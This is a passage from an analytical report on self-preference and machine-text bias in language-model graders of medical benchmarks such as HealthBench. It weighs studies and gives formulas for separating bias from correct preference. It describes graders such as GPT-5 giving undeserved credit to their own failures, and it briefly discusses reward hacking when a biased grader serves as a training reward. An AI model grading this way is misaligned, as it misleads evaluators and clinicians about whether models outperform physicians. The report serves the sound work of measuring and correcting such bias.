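A second study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), needs no reference verdict because it changes only the grader. It used 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence, a medical search service. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered every question, and the same eight then graded the answers. Each grader saw all eight answers to a question at once, in random order and without the models' names. It scored them from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and ranked them from best to worst.

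Their main measure compares the place that an answer gets from its own author with the average place it gets from the other seven graders:

$$D_j = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kj} - r_{jj}$$

Here $r_{kj}$ is the rank that grader $k$ gives to model $j$'s answer, with 1 as the best. A positive value means the model ranked its own answer higher than the other graders did. Since all the graders rank the same answer, the answer's quality alone doesn't produce a positive value.

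All eight graders favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The average places in this table are calculated from the win rates and mean ranks that Ansari and colleagues published.

| Grader | Average place it gave its own answers | Average place others gave them | Difference in rank | Difference in score (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
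| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

The two OpenAI graders showed the largest bias. GPT-5.6 Sol usually ranked its own answers first or second, while the other graders placed them in the middle of the field. Claude Opus 5's measured bias was much smaller, at +0.97, but this was nearly the largest it could have shown. The other graders already placed its answers second on average, so it could raise them by only about one place.

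The choice of measure matters for GPT-5.6 Terra, which scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other graders did but ranked them above 94% of the competition. Terra probably marks everyone strictly. Unlike the HealthBench figures from Pombal and colleagues, the score difference isn't centred to remove a grader's general strictness, so it mixes strictness with self-preference. General strictness doesn't decide the winner when one model grades both sides of a comparison, so Terra's ranks are the better warning of bias there.

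Ansari and colleagues also tested 200 simulated consultations, in which each model played the physician and a Mistral model played the patient. The average bias was smaller there, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, and didn't clearly vary with medical specialty or as the conversation grew from two turns to eight. Showing the graders who had written each answer made little difference.

When the graders ranked 100 of the questions without the five scoring criteria, the average bias was 1.26 places, about the same as with them. This experiment is too narrow to support Ansari and colleagues' conclusion that rubric design is not an effective way to control self-preference. The criteria were five general questions, the same for every answer, and a grader's own preferences can affect a score for "clinical utility" far more easily than a score for mentioning a specific drug interaction. The graders' rankings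 also didn't have to follow their scores.

The format probably made the bias larger than it would be on HealthBench. Graders saw the competing answers side by side, as in pairwise comparison, where self-preference tends to be strongest. A HealthBench grader sees one response and one criterion at a time. Even that doesn't guarantee neutrality, since on IFEval Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference when graders received criteria one at a time than when they received them all together.

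Ansari and colleagues tested no physician-written answers, and physicians had not finished reviewing the models' answers when the study appeared. The results show that a grader's scores for its own answers differ from other graders' scores in a predictable direction, but not which grader was right about a particular answer.

### How much bias would erase a lead over physicians

Neither study tells us directly how much of a published lead over physicians comes from the grader. They do make it possible to work out how large the bias would have to be. If $b$ stands for the points that a grader wrongly adds to an author's score, or takes away if negative, then:

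$$\text{published lead} = \text{true lead} + (b_{\text{model}} - b_{\text{physicians}})$$

Centred scores are enough for this calculation because subtracting one error from the other cancels the grader's average error.

When GPT-5 graded itself and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HealthBench, its centred score was +4.6 for itself and +2.0 for Sonnet, which shifted the gap in its own favour by 2.6 points. That shift is more than twice the 1.1-point lead over Claude Opus 4.7 that The Decoder reports for GPT-5.4 on HealthBench Professional.

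The second number is missing for physicians because GPT-5 never graded a physician's answer in the study, so it has to be assumed. The table shows how a range of assumptions would change the two leads over physicians that OpenAI published for GPT-5.4, which were 15.3 points inside ChatGPT for Clinicians and 4.4 points outside it. Negative values mean that physicians would have been ahead.

| Assumed centred score for physicians | What the assumption means | Shift in the model's favour | What is left of the 4.4-point lead | What is left of the 15.3-point lead |
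|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4.6 | GPT-5 treats physicians like itself | 0.0 | 4.4 | 15.3 |
| +2.0 | Like Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 12.7 |
| 0.0 | Like the average model | 4.6 | −0.2 | 10.7 |
| −2.6 | Like Gemma 3 27B, the model it treated worst | 7.3 | −2.9 | 8.0 |
| −5.0 | Worse than any model in the study | 9.6 | −5.2 | 5.7 |
| −10.7 | Far worse than any model in the study | 15.3 | −10.9 | 0.0 |

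If GPT-5 grades physicians as it grades an average model, its bias toward its own answers is enough to explain the 4.4-point lead, even without a separate bias against human writing. Anyone citing the lead as evidence that the model answers better than physicians should first check the grader.

To erase the 15.3-point lead, the grader would have to treat physicians about eight points worse than the model it treated worst. A shift that large is possible for a language model. As grader, Gemma 3 4B moved the gap between itself and GPT-5 by 23 points. But it agreed with the reference vote on only 71% of HealthBench verdicts, the lowest figure of the twelve, so it would be a poor choice for this job. With a grader like GPT-5, bias could plausibly account for a third or even half of the lead, but only an extreme reaction to physicians' writing could account for all of it.

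It's hard to say which row is closest to the truth. A preference for machine-written text would push physicians down the table, but general strictness could push them up. If a grader withholds a fixed share of the points each author has earned, physicians, who scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, would lose fewer points than a higher-scoring author.

None of this applies to the comparison that OpenAI published in June 2026, in which physicians did the judging.

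### What the calculation assumes

The table applies GPT-5's bias to a comparison that GPT-5.4 reportedly graded. GPT-5's figure is only a rough guide to its successor's, because bias can differ a lot between models from one developer. Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 extra points, while the 12B and 27B versions scored themselves 2.1 and 1.1 points too low. The study by Ansari and colleagues makes it seem unlikely that OpenAI's newer models are free of this bias, but its rank differences can't be converted into HealthBench points.

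The reasoning setting may also matter. Pombal and colleagues ran the commercial models at their default settings, but GPT-5.4 reportedly graded at low effort. On IFEval, GPT-5's self-preference ratio was 1.71 at low effort and 1.60 at high effort, a difference well within the error. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio rose from 0.98 at its default setting to 1.56 at low effort, although its verdicts became more accurate. Its mild result on HealthBench might not hold at a different setting.

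The 4.6-point bias may also not carry over from HealthBench to HealthBench Professional, which is harder. GPT-5 scored about 71 points on HealthBench by the reference vote, while GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on HealthBench Professional. If a grader favours its own models by giving them credit for failures, its bias could be larger on the harder benchmark because there are more failures. If it does so mainly by withholding less of the credit they earned, its bias could be smaller because they earned fewer points. HealthBench Professional's deduction for long answers matters less because it doesn't depend on the grader's verdicts.

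The reference vote also adds uncertainty. GPT-oss-120B was one of the five voters, and GPT-5's ratio rises when the researchers exclude its model family from the vote, so 1.54 is probably an underestimate. If GPT-5 was right to be strict where the voters were lenient, some of the apparent bias is actually better grading.

An evaluator can measure the missing number directly from a sample of physicians' answers and a sample of the model's answers to the same tasks, with trustworthy verdicts on both. For each sample, the evaluator subtracts the trusted score from the grader's score. The difference between the two results is the shift. HealthBench Professional has only 525 tasks, which limits the precision. With 5,000 conversations, the interval around GPT-5's +4.6 was about half a point either way. With 525, it would be at least 1.6 points either way, and the interval around the shift would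 be wider because it depends on two such estimates. That is precise enough to test whether bias explains a 15-point lead, but it could easily leave a 4-point lead in doubt.

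## Separate bias from a correct preference for better answers

A grader that gives its own developer's model the highest score may be right. GPT-5's 4.6-point advantage when it graded itself on HealthBench is measured against the vote of five other graders, and GPT-5 may have recognised good points in its answers that they missed. Four explanations could account for such a result, and each predicts something different.

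| Explanation | Observation that would set it apart |
|---|---|
| The model's answers are better | Physicians and unrelated graders confirm the verdicts that put it ahead |
| The grader can't judge the task and errs at random | It gives just as much undeserved credit to other models' answers that fail in the same places |
| Training fitted the model to this grader or rubric | The lead shrinks under criteria from independent physicians, or undeserved credit rises only after the training |
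| The grader is biased | It gives its own answers more undeserved credit than equally poor answers from others, on the same criteria |

Several of these can be true together. A model might deserve a 10-point lead and get 14.

Random error is the least likely of the four to produce a lead over physicians. Like equal leniency, it narrows the gap. If a grader gets a random 10% of its verdicts wrong on a rubric of equally weighted positive criteria, a true lead of 20 points shrinks to 16. Random error is a bigger problem when measuring bias, because an error-prone grader will often pass its own bad answers, which looks like self-preference until someone checks how often it passes other models' bad answers.

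### Training towards the grader or the rubric

OpenAI uses its physicians' feedback to improve ChatGPT and to create rubrics, but it didn't say in its June 2026 announcement whether it also uses a grader's verdicts as a reward during training. *ClinAlign* (2026), a study of training medical models on clinicians' preferences, describes rubric criteria as an increasingly common training signal. It also warns that models trained with rubrics derived from a benchmark's own material can overfit, improving on the benchmark but not in other clinical situations.

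If a developer has trained a model towards a rubric, the grader's verdicts can all be correct, and graders from other developers would confirm them. But the model's lead should shrink if other physicians wrote new criteria for the same conversations.

Training towards a grader is more troublesome. If one model's verdicts were the reward, the trained model could learn whatever wording that grader tends to pass, including wording that should fail. The result would look the same as self-preference or family preference, although a competitor's model trained on the same verdicts would benefit too. The cleanest test, which usually only the developer can run, is to have the same grader mark answers from before and after the training and see whether undeserved credit has gone up. The distinction matters less to someone reading the published score, because undeserved credit inflates the score whatever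 its cause.

Pombal and colleagues expect the two problems to make each other worse. They think a biased grader used as a reward would speed up reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn the reward without doing the task better. They leave testing this to future work.

### Tasks with checkable answers

The simplest way to check whether a grader is right to prefer its own answers is to use questions whose correct answers are known. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* with maths problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and short programs. Eleven graders from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Each grader judged every pair twice, once in each order, and could call a tie.

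Models that were better at a task were also better at grading it, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. They also chose their own answers more often, but mostly when those answers were correct. Chen and colleagues took pairs in which exactly one answer was correct and measured how often a grader that picked its own answer was right. For the two strongest graders, Qwen 2.5 72B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this share was 97% and 95% on maths, and between 81% and 89% on the other two tasks.

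As a grader, Qwen 2.5 72B still chose its own answer when it was the wrong one, 86% of the time on maths and 73% on the knowledge questions. Stronger models tended to do this more than weaker ones, most clearly on these two tasks.

A hypothetical example shows how both results can hold. In 100 pairs with one correct answer each, the grader wrote the correct answer in 95. It picks its own answer in 90 of those 95 pairs, and in 4 of the 5 where it was wrong. Of its 94 votes for itself, 90 (96%) are legitimate. But it also votes for itself in 80% of the pairs where it was wrong, so a strong grader can be accurate on average and still judge its own mistakes poorly.

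GPT-5 shows a similar pattern on HealthBench. It failed fewer criteria by the reference vote than any of the other eleven models, and it had the highest self-preference ratio when grading its own failures.

Chen and colleagues call a model's vote for its own wrong answer "harmful" self-preference. The term fairly describes the vote's effect but does little to explain its cause. If Qwen got a problem wrong because it misunderstood the algebra, it might have voted for any answer with the same mistake, whoever wrote it.

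### How the grader treats other models' wrong answers

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, supplied the missing comparison. They started with questions on which the grader's answer was worse than an opponent's. For each one they found a third model whose answer was also worse than that opponent's, put it in the place of the grader's own answer, and had the grader vote again. The difference between the two votes is their measure of self-preference:

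$$\text{self-preference} = p_{\text{own}} - p_{\text{other}}$$

Here $p_{\text{own}}$ is the probability that the grader votes for its own worse answer over the opponent's better one, and $p_{\text{other}}$ is the probability that it votes for the third model's worse answer over that same better answer. The second vote doesn't include the grader's own answer, so if the grader only has trouble telling which answer is better, the two probabilities should be about equal.

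They applied this baseline to four earlier sets of experiments, including those of Chen and colleagues. The table shows how much it changes a few of the results. The third column is the first figure minus the last.

| Grader and task | Vote for its own worse answer | Vote for other models' worse answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, general requests | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, maths | 30.6% | 35.7% | −5.1 |
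| Qwen 2.5 72B, maths | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, knowledge questions | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, knowledge questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |

The smallest Qwen model was in effect choosing at random. It treated its own worse answers and other models' worse answers alike, but counting only its votes for its own would have made it look heavily biased. The large models favoured their own mistakes over other models' mistakes on the same questions by about 20 points, although the maths figure for Qwen 2.5 72B comes from only 20 questions. The large models' results matter most for a medical benchmark because developers tend to choose large, capable models as graders.

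#### The 89.6% figure

Roytburg and colleagues describe their main figure, 89.6%, inconsistently. According to the abstract, about half of the earlier findings remain statistically significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass". According to the introduction, the grader's uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference, which matches the conclusion that 10.4% is real. According to the lay summary of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* on the conference website, 89.6% of reported instances lack the sign of true self-preference.

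The results table supports the introduction. For every combination of grader and dataset, it lists the percentage by which the vote for the grader's own worse answers falls after subtracting the baseline. The simple average is 89.6% across 50 combinations, which exclude four from news summarisation, and 93.5% across all 54. So the figure is an average relative reduction, not the share of combinations in which self-preference disappeared, because 28 of the 54 still show a statistically significant preference. The average also includes falls of more than 100%, which occur when a grader votes more for other models' worse answers than for its own.

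The study that reports the 89.6% figure starts by counting every vote for the grader's own worse answer. A grader that chose at random would start near 50%, so subtracting the baseline is bound to remove most of the starting amount. Pombal and colleagues' ratio of 1.54 already uses unrelated models' failures as its baseline, so it already includes much of this correction. The 89.6% therefore shouldn't be read as the share of GPT-5's bias on HealthBench that is noise.

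#### How good the match is

The two worse answers only have to lose to the same opponent, so they may differ in quality. If one contains a slip in the last line and the other is nonsense, a grader would be right to prefer the first. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only third models with similar overall accuracy, and again using only answers with the same mistake as the grader's. The results were consistent with the main ones, though less precise. The second check helps test whether graders pass their own errors merely because they believe them. If that were the whole explanation, the preference should disappear when another model makes the same error.

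Their rerun of the summarisation experiments by Panickssery and colleagues shows how a doubtful match can distort the result. GPT-4 favoured other models' weaker summaries over its own weaker ones by 18 to 23 points, the reverse of self-preference. But the third models were Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all released well after GPT-4, so their weaker summaries may still have been better than GPT-4's.

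The baseline also casts doubt on a popular remedy, having the grader reason before it votes. Chen and colleagues found that graders picked their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first, and that models built for long reasoning did so least often. After subtracting the baseline, Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit. Reasoning can make a grader more accurate without reducing its bias toward its own answers. On maths, the remaining preference of Qwen 2.5 14B was −2.8 points when it voted at once and +18.4 when it reasoned first.

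### Answers of equal quality

Another approach is to compare answers that are equally good, so that quality gives the grader no reason to prefer its own. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer 100 general requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10 on five qualities, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other.

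Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equally good one, shown in both orders. Yang and colleagues recorded how often the model chose its own answer both times. They then subtracted a baseline, which was how often it chose an arbitrarily designated answer both times when both answers came from other models. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs against a baseline of 43%, a bias of 31 points towards itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19% against a baseline of 42%, a bias of 23 points against itself. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' and three had a bias close to zero.

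A result close to zero doesn't always mean the grader is fair. Llama 3.2 3B almost always changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed, so it chose the designated answer in both orders less than 1% of the time, whether or not that answer was its own. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested graders on pairs of answers at least 2.5 points apart, and treated them as competent only if they picked the better answer at least 80% of the time.

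Many of the pairs treated as equal must contain a real difference in quality, because GPT-5's and Gemini's scores differed by more than 0.25 points on over half of the individual answers. Three human experts sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of equal quality and agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs. That is respectable for deliberately close cases, but the two scorers could still undervalue something that LongCat does well, in which case LongCat's preference for its own answers would be partly correct.

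None of the 20 models was from OpenAI, so the study can't show whether GPT-5 favours itself. It does rule out the general claim that capable graders favour themselves, so an evaluator has to test the particular grader.

### The same controls on rubric verdicts

Pombal and colleagues applied several controls of this kind to HealthBench. GPT-5 wrote the best answers of the twelve models by the reference vote, and a strong model's failures may be subtle ones that any grader would miss. If so, GPT-5's ratio of 1.54 would partly reflect how hard its failures are to detect. The table shows the results under each control.

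| Comparison for GPT-5 as grader of its own answers | Self-preference ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| All ten unrelated models | 1.54 (1.44–1.64) |
| Only unrelated models in the top third for quality | 1.38 (1.29–1.49) |
| Criteria that both GPT-5 and GPT-oss-120B failed | 1.30 (1.18–1.46) |
| Criteria that both GPT-5 and Qwen 3 235B failed | 1.44 (1.30–1.59) |
| Criteria that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed | 1.46 (1.32–1.62) |

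Restricting the comparison to good models lowers the ratio to 1.38, and GPT-5's excess of undeserved credits falls from about 350 to about 275 over the 5,000 conversations. The match is loose because only Qwen 3 235B and Gemma 3 27B qualified, and they scored 60.5 and 58.6 against GPT-5's 71.2. A closer match might have lowered the ratio further, but no unrelated model in the study was good enough to provide one.

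This control changes the conclusion for other graders. Qwen 3 235B's ratio drops from 1.12 to 0.95, so its apparent self-preference disappears. The ratio rises from 0.90 to 1.13 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 1.16 to 1.35 for Gemma 3 4B. An uncorrected ratio slightly above or below 1 is weak evidence for or against self-preference.

The comparison on shared failures is more convincing because it holds the conversation and the criterion fixed. It is close to a rubric version of Roytburg and colleagues' baseline. Each pair of models had about 7,500 to 8,800 failed criteria in common, and GPT-5 was 30% to 46% more likely to wrongly mark a criterion as met for its own answer than for the other model's. Any difficulty in grading a criterion should have affected both answers.

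Two answers can fail the same criterion by different amounts. Suppose a criterion requires the response to mention both chest pain and breathlessness as reasons to call an ambulance. An answer that mentions chest pain and "trouble getting air when lying down" nearly passes, while one that mentions neither clearly fails. If more of GPT-5's failures are near misses, even an unbiased grader would excuse its failures more often.

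The control for difficulty makes that less likely to be the full explanation. Pombal and colleagues grouped responses by the share of correct verdicts across all twelve graders. In the groups with 70–80%, 80–90% and over 90% correct verdicts, GPT-5's ratio was 1.63, 1.57 and 1.80. If confusion over hard cases explained the whole effect, the ratio should have been close to 1 within each group, especially the last, where grading was easiest. Among harder responses, with 60–70% correct verdicts, the ratio was 1.31, but the interval runs from 0.90 to 1.78.

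None of these controls can correct a mistake in the reference vote. LiveCodeBench avoids that problem because a program decides whether each answer is correct, and GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own failures as another model's when both had failed the same test. The intervals are very wide, and medical criteria differ from unit tests, but the result rules out the possibility that GPT-5's self-preference is only an artifact of other graders' judgments.

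The vote may undervalue GPT-5 on HealthBench. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has no obvious reason to favour an OpenAI model, also scored GPT-5 higher than the vote did, by 1.9 points after centring. If Sonnet's score is right, GPT-5's bias towards itself is about 2.8 points, not 4.6. OpenAI published a 4.4-point lead for GPT-5.4 over physicians. Assuming the grader treats physicians like an average model, subtracting 2.8 points leaves physicians 1.6 points behind, while subtracting 4.6 puts them slightly ahead. One grader's scores are weak evidence for the smaller correction, but the example shows that the choice of reference verdict can change who comes out ahead when a lead is small.

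### From pairwise choice to rubric verdicts

Chen et al., Roytburg et al. and Yang et al. all used pairwise comparison, while HealthBench uses separate yes-or-no verdicts, so the sizes of their effects don't carry over to HealthBench. Qwen 2.5 72B voted for its own wrong maths answers 86% of the time, whereas GPT-5 gave undeserved credit on 8.3% of the HealthBench criteria it failed. A pairwise grader has to weigh two whole answers and can choose the more familiar one when they are close, while a rubric grader has a physician's written description of what to look for.

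The direction of a grader's bias may carry over better. Four models appear in both Yang and colleagues' study and Pombal and colleagues' study, although the version of Qwen 3 235B may differ.

| Grader | Excess choice of its own answer, pairwise | Self-preference ratio on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | +18 points | 1.03 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +15 points | 1.10 |
| Qwen 3 235B | +9 points | 1.12 |
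| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −23 points | 0.93 |

The signs match in all four cases, but the sizes are unrelated, and Sonnet's ratio is too close to 1 to classify. With only four models, the signs could match by chance. A pairwise test is a reasonable way to screen out a suspicious grader, but it can't be used to calculate how many points to adjust a score by.

Chen and colleagues found that models that answer well also grade well. This probably applies to criteria that leave the medical judgement to the grader, and matters less for criteria that state the correct answer. Both kinds of criteria still need a baseline, since any grader makes mistakes and some of those mistakes will favour its own answers. Roytburg and colleagues suggest rubrics as a better way to match answers on subjective tasks, because a single preference vote doesn't show what each answer got wrong.

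On the evidence so far, incompetence explains much of what earlier pairwise studies called self-preference, but it doesn't explain GPT-5's behaviour on HealthBench. A real bias is the most likely reason its ratio stays between 1.3 and 1.5 on shared failures. Whether GPT-5.4 behaves the same way is unknown.

An evaluator comparing a model with physicians can use the same control by collecting the criteria that both the model's answer and the physician's answer failed, and counting how often the grader excused each answer. This needs a lot of criteria. If both answers failed 400 of the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional, and the grader excused them at GPT-5's rates of 8.3% and 5.4%, the counts would be about 33 and 22, a difference that could easily be chance. HealthBench, with 48,562 criteria, is much more suitable if physicians have answered enough of its conversations.

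## Test whether the grader favours machine-written text over physicians' text

Like most studies of self-preference, those of GPT-5 used only answers written by models, so they can't show whether the grader marks physicians down.

Suppose a grader adds 3 points to every model's answers, including its own, its relatives' and competitors', and takes 4 points off physicians' answers (these numbers are invented). It has no self-preference or family preference and ranks the models correctly, but it overstates every model's lead over physicians by 7 points. Machine-text preference is therefore a more direct threat to the claim about physicians than self-preference or family preference.

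Such a preference is plausible because chatbots from different developers write in similar ways, often with headings, bullet points and a closing list of warning signs. A grader that writes the same way may give higher scores to answers with these features, whichever developer's model wrote them. Predictable wording may also raise scores. Wataoka and colleagues, cited by Ansari and colleagues, found that model graders gave higher ratings than people did to text with low perplexity, meaning text that a model can easily predict. A physician's clipped notes are probably less predictable to a model than another chatbot's prose. But Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was more closely related to answer length and to a grader's ability to recognise its own text than to perplexity, so predictable wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

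### Physicians prefer some model answers too

A grader that prefers models' answers to physicians' may be right. In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, Brooks, Blankson and colleagues (2026) asked 52 physicians to rank unlabelled answers to patients' questions from Reddit's r/AskDocs forum. For each question, one answer came from a verified physician on the forum, one from GPT-4 and one from Meta AI. The physicians ranked GPT-4's answer above the forum physician's in 118 of 150 comparisons. The average rank, from 1 (best) to 3 (worst), was 1.63 for GPT-4, 1.83 for Meta AI and 2.53 for the forum physicians.

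No language model did the grading, so a model grader's bias towards machine-written text can't explain that result. The baseline was weak, though, because the physicians had written for a public forum, whereas OpenAI gave its physicians unlimited time. More than half of the people who ranked the answers had been in practice for less than five years. Still, the physician panel in OpenAI's June 2026 comparison also preferred a model's answers.

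Clinicians in Rwanda preferred other clinicians' answers to models' answers in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026). The study used questions from community health workers, answered by five models and by local clinicians. Six other clinicians rated the answers from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria. The odds of a higher rating were 2.65 times as great for a clinician's answer as for a model's. Williams and colleagues call this a bias towards fellow humans, but the local clinicians may also have given better advice for Rwandan conditions. Physicians' preferences evidently depend on who wrote the answers and who is reading them, so one benchmark's results can't replace another's.

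The physicians whose ratings are compared with the grader's must not know which answers came from a model. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers consistently rated documents labelled as human-written as more correct than documents labelled as AI-generated. They generally preferred longer documents, but they rated a brief document labelled as human-written above a longer one labelled as AI-generated. If physicians reacted to labels similarly, they would undervalue the model's answers, and a fair grader would look biased towards machine-written text.

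### Subtract the physicians' preference from the grader's

The evaluator needs the grader's preference for the model minus blinded physicians' preference on the same pairs of answers:

$$M = p_{\text{grader}} - p_{\text{physicians}}$$

Here $p_{\text{grader}}$ is the share of pairs in which the grader chooses the model's answer over the physician's, and $p_{\text{physicians}}$ is the share in which a blinded panel of physicians does. A tie counts as half. A positive $M$ means the grader favours the model more than the panel does.

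These three invented cases show why a reader needs both shares.

| Case | Physicians choose the model | Grader chooses the model | $M$ | Who deserves to win, according to the physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 75% | +15 points | The model, by less than the grader suggests |
| B | 45% | 60% | +15 points | The physicians, although the grader picks the model |
| C | 75% | 75% | 0 | The model, by as much as the grader suggests |

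The grader is equally biased in A and B, but the bias changes the winner only in B. In C, the grader strongly prefers the model's answers but isn't biased relative to physicians.

For a rubric benchmark, blinded physicians can supply the trusted verdicts needed to measure the shift in the model's favour:

$$\text{shift} = \big[s_G(\text{model}) - s_G(\text{physician})\big] - \big[s_P(\text{model}) - s_P(\text{physician})\big]$$

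The subscript $G$ marks scores based on the grader's verdicts and $P$ marks scores based on the panel's. In an invented example, the grader's verdicts give the model 62 and the physicians 45, while the panel's give them 58 and 49. The model leads by 17 points under the grader and 9 under the panel, so the grader has added 8 points to the model's lead. This shift combines machine-text preference with any self-preference or family preference. To isolate machine-text preference, the evaluator should use answers from a model unrelated to the grader.

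#### When guessing looks like a preference

Random guessing can produce a large $M$ even when the grader doesn't favour machine-written text. Suppose physicians choose the model's answer in 10% of pairs. A grader that agrees with them on 60% of pairs and guesses at random on the rest will choose the model's answer in 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 50% = 26% of pairs, so $M$ is +16 points. If physicians had chosen the model's answer in 90% of pairs, the same guessing would give −16 points and look like a preference for physicians' text.

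The direction of the disagreements can distinguish the guessing grader from one that favours machine text. The evaluator measures how often the grader overrules physicians who preferred the human answer, and how often it overrules physicians who preferred the model's. The guessing grader does each 20% of the time, while a grader that favours machine text overrules physicians more often when they preferred the human answer. When physicians call a tie, an unbiased grader should choose each answer about equally often.

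Using more pairs narrows the uncertainty in $M$. If the grader and the physicians disagree on 30% of 200 pairs and $M$ is +15 points, the 95% interval is roughly 7 points either way. With 525 pairs, one for each HealthBench Professional task, it would be about 4.5 points either way.

### What comparisons with clinicians' text found

*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) compared graders with clinicians on 35 pairs of German discharge summaries. In each pair, a person wrote one summary and Alibaba's Qwen 3 235B wrote the other, with instructions to match the style of the human ones. Four clinicians compared each pair on five criteria, including which summary seemed human-written.

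| Who judged | Human summary preferred | Tie | Model's summary preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 84.6% | 8.0% | 7.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, given example judgements | 66.3% | 0% | 33.7% |

With ties counted as half, $M$ is about +22 points. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is unrelated to Qwen, so this looks like a preference for machine-written text without any preference for the grader's own model family.

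Guessing could explain that result, however. The percentages are consistent with 175 verdicts, one for each pair on each criterion. The clinicians preferred the human summary in 148 of them and the model's in 13, with 14 ties. The grader disagreed with the clinicians on 73 verdicts (41.7%). For these totals to be consistent, it must have disagreed with at least 7 of the 13 verdicts for the model's summary, but at most 52 (35%) of the 148 for the human one. A preference for machine text should produce the opposite pattern. Thirteen verdicts are too few to rule out bias, but the 22-point gap isn't good evidence of it.

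Two other graders provide better evidence. Google's MedGemma 27B agreed with the clinicians 54% of the time when the human summary came first and 30% when it came second. For Mistral's Magistral Small, the figures were 52% and 33%. Averaged over both orders, each grader agreed about 42% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Since the clinicians nearly always preferred the human summary and the graders rarely declared ties, this suggests that the graders tended to favour the model's text. Neither grader is related to Qwen. With 35 pairs, the eight-point shortfall is only suggestive.

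Pakull and colleagues also conclude that graders weren't mainly recognising their own text, because other graders switched to the model's summary more often than Qwen itself did when the order changed. These switches probably reflect position more than self-recognition, since a grader that always picks the summary shown first will switch to the model's summary when that one moves into first place. MedGemma changed its verdict with the order in 34% of cases, switching to the model's summary in 32% and to the human one in 2%.

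*The Unreliable Judges* (Alvarez-Arenas, Jimenez-Carretero et al., 2026) compared 71 human experts with six language models as judges of free-text answers. The models strongly favoured AI-written answers. Neither they nor the experts could reliably tell whether a person or an AI had written an answer, so the models were probably reacting to features of the text itself. The paper calls this self-preference, but favouring AI-written over human-written answers can also reflect a preference for machine-written text in general.

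Phrasing may be one such feature. *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* describes model graders that gave high accuracy scores to well-structured answers with clinically important errors, such as misstating how a disease is inherited. The graders also penalised cautious or imperfect phrasing more heavily than clinicians did. All the answers in that study came from language models, but a similar grader could undervalue a correct answer that a physician wrote hurriedly.

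These experiments mostly asked for a preference or an overall rating, so the bias may be smaller on HealthBench's more specific criteria.

### Length as a source of bias

Length is the best-documented way for machine text to gain an advantage. In experiments by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues, the model graders gave higher scores to longer answers and to those with more varied vocabulary, while the human experts did not. The researchers then altered the graders' internal activity, a technique called steering, and concluded that verbosity was a major cause of the bias. When they paired answers with the wrong questions, long answers kept their high scores but short ones did not.

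A rubric should prevent errors that blatant. Advice about insulin, however long, won't meet a criterion that requires recommending an ambulance. The greater risk is that the grader gives credit to a long answer that discusses a topic without stating what the criterion requires. Long answers also have more chances to meet a criterion properly, and they deserve credit when they do.

Ansari and colleagues found that an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher out of eight and scored 0.59 points more on their 0–5 scale. This estimate controls for the question, the grader, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position in the list. In simulated consultations, those twice as long ranked 1.7 to 3 places higher. These are associations, so longer text may have ranked higher partly because the additions were useful. Graders showed less self-preference on their own longer answers to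 single questions, but more on their own longer consultations. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference is correlated with output length.

Williams and colleagues measured how length affected the ratings that clinicians and models gave to the same answers. The table gives the factor by which each standardised unit of extra length multiplies the odds of a higher rating, so a value of 1 means no effect.

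| Rater | Odds ratio for length |
|---|---|
| MedGemma | 1.11 |
| Clinicians | 1.20 |
| GPT-5 | 1.20 |
| GPT-OSS | 1.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.38 |

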